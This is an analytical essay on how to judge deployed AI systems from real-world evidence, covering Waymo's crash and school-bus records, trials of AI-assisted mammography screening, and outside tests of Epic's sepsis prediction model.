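Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. That still holds for a new company with 100 cars. But Waymo now has about 3,000 cars, while Google's fleet had 55 when they wrote. A large improvement is also much easier to detect than a small one. If Waymo's cars have 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, a test with at least 80% power would need about 580 million miles, by an exact Poisson calculation. Waymo drove 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace its total would reach 580 million around the end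 of 2027.

### The deaths so far

*Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a page by a Texas injury lawyer, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars up to August 2026.

| Date and place | What happened | What the Waymo was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2025, San Francisco | At least five other vehicles were in a collision that killed one person | It was empty, and early reports did not blame it |
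| 14 September 2025, Tempe, Arizona | A motorcycle hit the Waymo's rear corner, and a second vehicle then struck the rider | Slowing to 8 mph to turn into a parking lot |
| 7 August 2026, Dallas | An SUV hit a pedestrian outside a crosswalk and threw him into the opposite lane | It was empty and touched him at about 5 mph |

The Los Angeles Times concludes that the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. But the speeds in the table come from Waymo's own reports, and Reyes points out that nobody has formally established what caused any of the three deaths.

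Waymo's published total of 271.3 million miles covers only the first two crashes, because the third happened later and in a city the total doesn't include. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over those miles. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the data are consistent with anything from 92% fewer deaths than human drivers to 2.4 times as many. If only deaths that Waymo caused should count, and there were none, the upper bound is 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is almost exactly the human rate.

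Neither comparison is quite fair. Counting both deaths makes Waymo look worse, because that count includes any death in a crash involving a Waymo, while the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Counting only the deaths Waymo caused makes it look better, because the national rate includes deaths that no driver caused. The national rate also covers freeways, country roads and motorcycles. Waymo has published local benchmarks for fatal crashes but doesn't yet compare its own record with them.

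One more death would noticeably change the estimate, and there may already have been one. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reports that a crash involving two Waymos on 16 November left one person with life-threatening injuries.

The death count therefore rules out only that Waymo's cars are several times deadlier than average drivers. The 95% fall in serious-injury crashes is a better reason to expect fewer deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to RAND on an engineers' mailing list, suggested measuring crashes instead of deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. This assumes that about the same share of crashes would be fatal as with human drivers, which seems reasonable on city streets but could be wrong if the software had a rare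 fault at high speed.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulations itself.

### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis, in software that controls aircraft. A common target for such software is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that software meets this target takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single computer. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

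They also rejected an obvious workaround, having separate teams write several programs and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 hours and their failures are independent, all three will almost never fail together. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and proving independence would take about as much testing as before.

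Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a tester starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees the program run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is roughly t/(t + s). After a year without failure, the program has about a 50% chance of lasting a second year and about a 1% chance of lasting another century. Any greater confidence in the program requires reasons besides the test.

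Conservative Bayesian inference is a way of adding those reasons. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. The conservative version asks for much less, such as "we are 90% confident that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate." It then assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits this statement. In the worst case, the 90% sits exactly at a tenth of the human rate, and the other 10% sits just above the human rate, where a clean record does least to expose it. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the cars are no worse than people is at least

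$$\frac{\theta e^{-ng}}{\theta e^{-ng}+(1-\theta)e^{-nh}}$$

where θ is the starting confidence, g is the rate the engineers were aiming for and h is the human rate. Someone who starts at 90% reaches 95% after 76 million clean miles. Someone who starts at 50% needs 300 million, which is more than RAND's figure, and someone who starts at 10% needs 524 million.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on the same mailing list, describes research that reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem by asking how much driving adds to earlier confidence. Its author considers this more realistic, since nobody would put a car on the road without many precautions. But he warns that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. An outsider who can't see a company's engineering evidence has little basis for starting at 90% rather than 50%.

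The formula also assumes that neither the car nor its surroundings change. The *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* post defends this assumption as a best case, because a claim that fails even when nothing changes is certainly too optimistic.

Crashes also can't be assumed to be independent when thousands of cars run the same program. All the cars in a fleet could fail at once, even if the fleet's record until then was excellent. According to Understanding AI, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go suddenly stopped across Wuhan in April 2026, some of them on freeways, which seems to have caused several crashes.

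### The school-bus fault

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars did this less dependably in the autumn of 2025 than they had before. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After the release, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on.

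On 22 September a Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a news report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that other such incidents were likely, given how many miles the cars were driving.

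Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed a fix in every affected car. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked whether there had been a suitable fix, because Austin's school district had by then documented 19 illegal passes, one while a student was still in the road (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" (Government Technology). NHTSA formally demanded information on 3 December, and a week later Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, reporting 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The cars already had the new software, so the recall required no further work on them.

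Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the November fix. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reports these preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The fix may have worked as designed here, since the car did stop and the remote worker made the mistake. But passengers and pedestrians depend on the whole service, including its remote workers.

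Austin had documented 23 passes by the time the Board opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency did so because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025 (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*).

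The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the period after it lasted almost a year, so most incidents could fall in the second period even if the rate had dropped sharply. Austin's count rose only from 19 to 23 in the two months after 24 November, although these included the Christmas holidays. To calculate the rate, an outsider would need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus. Waymo could count this from its recordings, but the recall filing doesn't include the number.

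### How an average hides a fault

Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin, where its cars also kept illegally passing school buses. The comparison counts only injury crashes, so it leaves out illegal passes that hit nobody.

The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that the passes were harmless. If none of the 23 passes in Austin hit anyone, we can conclude from the 3/n rule only that fewer than about 13% of such passes end in a collision, and even 1% would be alarming.

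Human drivers pass school buses too. In the January incident, five drove past the bus, four before the Waymo moved and one after. Waymo looked at how often people do this before it decided on the recall, but its filing gives no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its cars, even at their worst, were worse than local drivers. Unlike one driver's mistake, the faulty software rule was present in 3,067 cars at once.

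Outsiders found this fault because the buses carried cameras, which gave the school district a record that Waymo didn't control. Few other situations come with such a record. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* page lists reports that 13 Waymos drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area between 11 April and 18 May 2026. Three more did so in California on 5 November, and the next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

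California's vehicle regulator called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard" and banned the driverless cars from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. Waymo says the recent construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. If so, they would not have counted in its crash comparison even if the comparison had included freeways. The journalist Andrew Hawkins says in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that most human drivers would have had no trouble with these situations.

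Waymo told regulators in May 2026 that on faster roads its cars might slow down, but not stop, for floodwater too deep to cross (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)).

### Whether evidence survives an update

The August 2025 release shows that an update can introduce a new fault. Strictly speaking, each release is a new system that hasn't yet driven any miles, but Waymo's crash figures combine all releases. Waymo explains that dividing the miles further would leave too little data in each group for firm conclusions.

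The August release was in wide use for about seven weeks before the fix, and Waymo's cars drove roughly 20 million miles in that time. Human drivers would have had about 75 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, about 13. That difference is large enough to show that a release is safer than human drivers, but 20 million miles are too few to show that it is as safe as the previous release. A release that was a quarter more dangerous would have about 17 injury crashes, but an unchanged fleet would have at least 17 by chance about one time in five. The mileage is almost useless for comparing death rates, because average human drivers would probably have no deaths over that distance.

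Outsiders would struggle to make even this calculation. The recall report identifies releases by date, but a public crash report from the same autumn, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes the software only as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10". Sorting crashes by date wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Waymo installs releases gradually, so two versions can be on the road at the same time.

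Waymo says it doesn't rely on mileage to approve a release. It tests each candidate against set criteria and supports the decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk. Companies also commonly use simulation and regression tests, in which engineers rerun situations that an earlier version handled well to check that the new one does too. Successive versions share most of their design, so it would be a mistake to treat each as completely unknown.

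Waymo's record gives this reply some support. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers up to the end of 2025, and the figure was still 82% after another 101 million miles on newer software. An outsider can check both numbers about as well as the rest of Waymo's crash data. They are good evidence that the company's process usually produces safe releases. But this is a form of claim A, which is about releases in general, and it doesn't establish that the particular release a passenger is riding in is safe.

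The school-bus fault shows how the process can fail. Waymo released the August software even though it mishandled a situation that every learner driver studies. The company reported "successful validation" of the fix before installing it, but its cars kept passing school buses, in at least one case for a different reason. Engineers can add a test for a fault once they know about it, but regression tests offer much less protection against situations nobody thought to include.

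The public can't examine the tests. Waymo's safety page describes how the company approves releases but gives no results for individual ones. It also cites an independent audit which found that Waymo's remote-assistance programme follows industry best practice. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but it doesn't show how often the workers give wrong answers.

Regulators can see more than the public can. NHTSA can demand internal records, and California will lift its freeway ban only when Waymo has shown the state that it has corrected the problem. The public then has to trust the regulator's judgement of evidence it may never see.

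A public test of how Waymo's cars handle school buses would be fairly simple. To show with 95% confidence that a software release illegally passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, Waymo would need a record of 3,000 consecutive encounters without an illegal pass. A school district with cameras on its buses could check part of that record itself. Waymo would have to restart the count, or at least justify keeping it, whenever it changed the software that handles buses.

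## Breast screening: a randomised trial and what happened on deployment

A camera on a school bus shows fairly clearly whether a car passed illegally, but a reading of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) is harder to score because someone first has to establish whether the woman had cancer. If radiologists' opinions are used as the ground truth, a model that reads mammograms better than radiologists do will look worse than them.

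### When human opinions are the answer key

Suppose a panel of radiologists labels 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. A model gets 20 wrong, all of them scans that the panel got right. Scored against the panel's labels, the model would appear to make 70 errors (its 20 real errors plus the 50 scans that the panel mislabelled), and the panel would appear to make none.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a general formula for this bias:

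$$r = s\theta + \alpha(1-\theta)$$

θ is the share of the model's answers that are really correct, and r is the share that human graders mark as correct. The graders accept a fraction s of the correct answers and, by mistake, a fraction α of the wrong ones. If s is 95% and α is 10%, a model that is right 98% of the time gets a score of only 93.3%. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because the graders keep making the same kinds of mistake. A tester who knows s and α can work backwards to θ, but measuring them normally requires some cases where the truth is known.

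Human labels can also make a weak model look as good as experts. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored three radiologists and Google's Gemini 3 model against the majority opinion of five other radiologists on 500 chest X-rays. One task was to say whether an X-ray showed a support device, such as a pacemaker. Where all five agreed, the three radiologists were right 98% of the time and Gemini 72%. Where the five split three to two, the three radiologists were right 67% of the time and Gemini 62%. Nobody can reliably match a majority that could easily have gone the other way, so the human advantage almost disappears in such cases. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

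### Estimating accuracy from agreement

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) shows that it is sometimes possible to establish that a model is more accurate than people, even on tasks where nobody can find out the truth.

Suppose several equally accurate readers sort scans into "cancer" and "no cancer", and any two of them agree on 81% of the scans. Two readers who are both right must agree, so they are both right on at most 81% of the scans. If one reader being right makes it no less likely that another is, two readers with accuracy a are both right at least a² of the time. So a² is at most 0.81, and each reader's accuracy is at most 90%.

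Suppose a model agrees with the readers' majority vote on 94% of the scans. On some of those scans both are wrong, so the agreement rate overcounts the model's correct answers. On some of the other 6%, the model is right and the majority is wrong. If the model is right on at least half of the scans the majority gets wrong, these corrections are at least as common as the shared mistakes, and the model's accuracy is at least 94%. That is higher than the average reader's accuracy, and the conclusion holds even though nobody knows the right answer for any particular scan.

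The argument depends on two assumptions:

- Readers tend to be right on the same cases, or at least don't tend to be right on different ones.
- When the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. (With more than two possible answers, it must be at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one.)

Xu and colleagues tested both assumptions by asking ten people to pick the most common colour or shape in 100 computer-generated images, where the answer was known, and found that they held. For example, when the majority picked the wrong shape, the weaker of two models was right 58% of the time and the stronger 89%. They then applied the method to a language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average person's accuracy was at most about 88%, and that of a model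 from 2020 was at least 92%. Lehner had already used agreement between experts to estimate the accuracy of a system that was more accurate than they were (*Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, 2015).

The second assumption is risky for mammograms. A model that learned from radiologists' findings may overlook the same faint tumours they do. It would then agree with the majority where the majority is wrong, and the method would count their shared misses as correct answers. Xu and colleagues recommend checking for this by obtaining the truth for at least a few cases, and breast screening can obtain it for many more.

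### Biopsies and follow-up

If a mammogram looks suspicious, the screening service recalls the woman for more tests. If she still seems likely to have cancer, doctors take a tissue sample, or biopsy, which shows whether she does. Most women are never recalled, so researchers have to wait to see whether a cancer is found later. They count a cancer found between screening rounds, called an interval cancer, as one that screening missed. This is slightly unfair, since some of these tumours were too small to see at the time or hadn't started to grow, but it is equally unfair to people and models.

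The length of follow-up makes a big difference. For *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran version 1.2 of Google's mammography system on past examinations of 115,973 women from five services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). They followed the women's records for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round. Of the 2,001 cancers, radiologists had found 876 at the original screening. Another 336 were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings, and 789 were found at the next screening.

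Google's system had a sensitivity of 91.3% on the first 876 cancers and 54.1% on all 2,001, with the same model and scans. The shorter follow-up would have made the system look good on its own but worse than the radiologists, who had by definition found all 876. With the full follow-up, the first radiologist to read each scan had a sensitivity of 43.7%, below the system's 54.1%. The system had also flagged about 280 women whose cancers nobody found until later. Without follow-up, all of them would have counted as false alarms.

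### The Swedish trial

The study of Google's system compared it with decisions that radiologists had already made. A randomised trial can show what happens when radiologists use AI to decide whom to recall. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports on the largest completed trial of this kind, Sweden's MASAI trial.

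Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI, and later excluded 19. Without AI, two radiologists read each examination. With AI, software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them look for cancer. The software was Transpara version 1.7.0, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, and anyone can use them to recalculate the sensitivities and interval-cancer rates.

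| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Because AI reduces radiologists' workload, it could be worth using even if it found no more cancers, as long as it didn't make screening much worse. The trial's limit for "much worse" was 20% more interval cancers. The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper bound is below 1.20, so AI passed.

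The trial passed narrowly. By the usual approximation, two more interval cancers among the 53,043 women screened with AI would have raised the top of the confidence interval to 1.21, and the trial would have failed. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from 62 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 32 more.

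The rise in sensitivity is firmer, since chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time. However, screening with AI found 76 more cancers while interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Even if interval cancers hadn't fallen at all, the extra 76 would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4%, over two thirds of the improvement.

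Some of these cancers would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may have saved lives. Others might never have caused harm, and treating them did the women no good. Doctors call finding such harmless cancers overdiagnosis. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers that hadn't yet spread into surrounding tissue. This is mildly reassuring, because harmless cancers are more common in the second group. Results from the next screening round would help, since early detection should leave fewer cancers to find then.

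MASAI tests radiologists working with AI. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial doesn't show that Transpara alone would do better than a radiologist, or even as well. It does test whether a screening service could safely replace two readers with this combination, at least in Sweden and with that version of Transpara.

This comparison, unlike Waymo's, also doesn't rely on disputable adjustments. The trial assigned women at random to screening with or without AI, so the two groups should differ only by chance, and the confidence intervals allow for that.

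### A model that answers only when it is confident

Germany's PRAIM study tested a product that often gives no answer. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The product, Vara MG, scores each examination from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks, and then does one of three things:

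- If the score is very low, it tags the examination "normal".
- If the score is very high, it waits for the radiologist's decision. If she sees nothing suspicious, it displays a warning, marks the area and asks her to look again.
- Otherwise it makes no prediction, and she reads the examination as usual.

This is selective prediction, which means letting a model answer only when its per-case signal is good and passing the other cases to a person. Here the signal is the score. These were the results for the 260,739 women whose examinations at least one radiologist read with the product:

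| Output | Examinations | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident normal | 154,891 | 59.4% | Radiologists found 20 cancers anyway |
| No prediction | 101,889 | 39.1% | Radiologists read them as usual |
| Confident suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% | 2,233 warnings shown, leading to 204 cancers |

Radiologists found cancer in only about one in 7,700 examinations tagged "normal". This rate can't be compared with human error rates over all examinations, because the product had selected the easiest ones. To judge a selective model, an outsider needs to know how many cases it answers, how often those answers are wrong and how well people do on the rest.

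The 20 cancers also include only those that radiologists noticed. In the group without AI, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had tagged "normal" without showing them the tag, almost twice the rate in the AI group. The difference could be due to chance or to which examinations radiologists read with AI, but it could also mean that seeing the tag made them look less carefully. Counting interval cancers would show how many were missed, but that takes two to three years of follow-up.

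Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". Radiologists would have had 57% fewer examinations to read, and the service would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI, with 15% fewer recalls. This calculation again leaves out any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

#### How the radiologists' choices biased the comparison

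In PRAIM's main result, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. These figures depend on a large statistical adjustment. Before the adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and radiologists recalled 16% more women with AI.

The adjustment was necessary because PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use AI for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before choosing. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in Vara's software and then switched to their old software for the rest, for practical reasons such as a zoom function that Vara's software lacked for part of the study. This gave the AI group more than its share of healthy women, which made AI look worse at finding cancer. Some pairs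 of radiologists also used AI much more than others, and the pairs may have differed in how readily they recalled women.

The researchers learned of this during the study and changed their planned analysis. They estimated how likely each pair of radiologists was to use AI on an examination with a given tag. They gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have fallen into either group, so that they compared similar examinations read by similar pairs. As a check, they applied the method to a placebo, an imaginary intervention that couldn't have had any effect. The estimated difference was 0.8%, close to the zero expected from an unbiased method, but the interval of −9.9% to 11.6% was wide enough that the check could have missed a bias of several per cent.

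The researchers published their code, so other statisticians can examine the method. But readers have to accept a statistical model to believe PRAIM's result, while they can calculate MASAI's with simple division. The two studies support each other, since both found more cancers with AI without a clear increase in false alarms.

PRAIM found one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are still confined to a milk duct and may never become dangerous. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, but the interval runs from −4.3% to 21.3%. Much of the gain in PRAIM could therefore have been overdiagnosis, a possibility that is harder to rule out than in MASAI.

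PRAIM's result, like Waymo's record, is also an average over several versions of the product. Vara, some of whose staff helped write the paper, updated the product ten times during the study and changed the underlying models three times.

PRAIM's data also show how badly the wrong answer key can distort a comparison. Elangovan and colleagues rescored the examinations that radiologists had read without AI, using the radiologists' majority opinion as the correct answer. The software was 56% accurate and a simulated human reader was 97% accurate. But they drew the simulated reader's answers at random from the same opinions that made up the answer key, so it was bound to be right wherever the two radiologists agreed. The 56% also appears to count every examination without a "normal" tag as suspected cancer, although the software had made no prediction about most of them.

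### Google's system at two London services

In the NHS study of past examinations, Google's system found more cancers than the first reader but had slightly lower specificity, 94.3% against 95.2%. That means 57 false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer instead of 48. Kelly and colleagues had agreed beforehand to accept a specificity up to five percentage points lower than the first reader's, which would have allowed 98 false alarms, about twice the first reader's number. They warn that specificity can hide important differences of this kind.

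Between November 2023 and February 2024 they ran the system live at two of the five services, which together cover 12 sites in London. The system read new mammograms as they arrived, but its results didn't affect anyone's care. The researchers had set its operating threshold, the score above which it would recall a woman, using scans from around 2016. After about two weeks they compared its recall rates with those of the first readers:

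| | Service 1: Google's system | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: Google's system | Service 2: first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| After the reset | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The system would have recalled about three times as many women as the first reader at one service and more than twice as many at the other. The researchers then raised the threshold, aiming to keep the system within two percentage points of the first reader. They achieved this at the first service but not at the second, where the system still recalled twice as many women as the first reader.

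#### Why a good AUROC didn't prevent this

The system's AUROC was 0.98 on both the past scans and in live use, with a similar short follow-up for each. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it stays the same if all the scores rise by the same amount, but more of them then cross a fixed threshold. For example, if a service recalls every woman who scores above 60 and a new scanner adds 15 points to every score, the service will now recall every woman who would previously have scored above 45.

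| | Scores of healthy women | Scores of women with cancer | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 10, 25, 40, 55 | 70, 85 | Both women with cancer |
| New scanner | 25, 40, 55, 70 | 85, 100 | Both women with cancer and one healthy woman |

With either scanner, every woman with cancer scores higher than every healthy woman, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But with the new scanner, the service recalls a healthy woman. Raising the threshold to 75 solves the problem without changing the model.

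The shift in London had several likely causes. One was newer scanners. Even in the earlier data, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer scanner model and 6.3% of those scanned on the same maker's older model. The mix of women had also changed, and radiologists had become better at avoiding false alarms, which widened the gap between them and the system.

A hospital therefore can't use a published AUROC, however accurate, to predict how many women a product will recall there. It has to test the threshold on its own recent scans. Kelly and colleagues think resetting the threshold can compensate for moderate changes, but that a large change in the images may require retraining the model.

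Outsiders would find it much harder to detect a threshold that had become too high than one that had become too low. A service can count recalls without knowing who has cancer, so an excess shows up within days. A system that recalled too few women would at first seem to produce fewer false alarms, and many of the cancers it missed would emerge only over the next three years. Only 73 of the 9,266 women in the London study had a cancer found at screening, so if a system found 90% of those cancers, its true sensitivity could easily be seven percentage points higher or lower.

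Checking how well the system works for particular groups of women takes even longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. Even their study of past scans had only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity. They found no consistent sign that the system did worse for any group, but this is weak evidence for the smallest groups.

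### What Britain's EDITH trial will add

Britain has begun a larger trial called EDITH, which the government announced in February 2025 in *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*. Recruitment has since started in Cambridge, the first of the trial's sites, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The plan is to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups:

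- In the control group, two people read each mammogram.
- In the second group, AI takes the place of the second reader.
- In the third group, AI reads first and sends low-risk mammograms to one person and high-risk ones to two.

EDITH randomly assigns each clinic day to a group. At least one person reads every mammogram, and people make all final recall decisions, so the trial won't test AI working alone either.

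EDITH should help answer the question MASAI left open. Each group of 220,000 women would have about 660 interval cancers over three years if the rate were about three per 1,000, which Kelly and colleagues assumed where a service had no figure of its own. If AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, the difference observed in Sweden, a typical result would be a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.98, which excludes 1.

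EDITH also has a much stricter limit on recalls than the study of Google's system, which allowed five percentage points. In EDITH, AI-assisted screening passes only if it leads to at most two additional recalls per 1,000 women. This limit isn't directly comparable with the London figures, because EDITH counts recalls after people have reviewed disagreements, while the London figures are for the system alone.

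EDITH will also compare products. LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* quotes Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of the trial's leaders, as saying that her team had tested four AI systems for accuracy before the trial. The organisers assign each centre one product at random. A centre with good results might simply have good radiologists, so towards the end the researchers will also run the participating companies' systems on stored mammograms from the trial. This should show which product works best with which make of scanner, which a hospital needs to know before choosing a product.

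The London problem should also be easier to catch. The University of Warwick's *Information for the public* describes a set-up period at each centre, during which two experts read every mammogram while staff check that the AI works as expected.

Recruitment continues until November 2028, and the first main analysis will cover only cancers found and women recalled. Counting the interval cancers requires more than three years of follow-up, so the full results can't be ready before the end of 2031. By then the makers will probably have replaced the versions in the trial. Transpara 1.7.0 was already more than three years old when The Lancet published MASAI's interval-cancer results. EDITH's researchers plan to develop a method for monitoring AI products after a national rollout. Hospitals would need such a method to tell whether a newer version is as good as the one in the trial.

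## The Epic sepsis alert: a maker's figures and outside tests

Britain is running a large trial of AI in breast screening before deciding whether to use it nationally. In the United States, by contrast, hundreds of hospitals switched on a model that warns of sepsis before independent researchers published a large test of it.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to help doctors recognize it. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

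### Version 1 in Michigan

The first version assigned a fixed weight to each item in a patient's record, such as a blood pressure or a prescription, and added up the weights. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation.

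Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked this at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. This was an external validation, a test of a finished model by people other than its maker on data from elsewhere. Over 38,455 hospital stays the AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. The published totals give these counts at the hospital's threshold of 6:

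| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alerts were right (the model's positive predictive value), so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Doctors were already treating most of the 843 sepsis cases the alert caught. Only 183 of the patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so the hospital got about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

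Epic and the Michigan team got such different results partly because they defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explains that Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

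Later tests suggest that the Michigan result wasn't unusually low. In nine other hospitals, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The model issued an alert in 7,183 of those visits, and sepsis began within six hours of the alert in only 7.6% of them. Counting sepsis at any time during the stay raises the figure to 31%, but in half of those cases the alert came after the sepsis had started.

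### Epic's other models

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
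| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death in the coming months | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |

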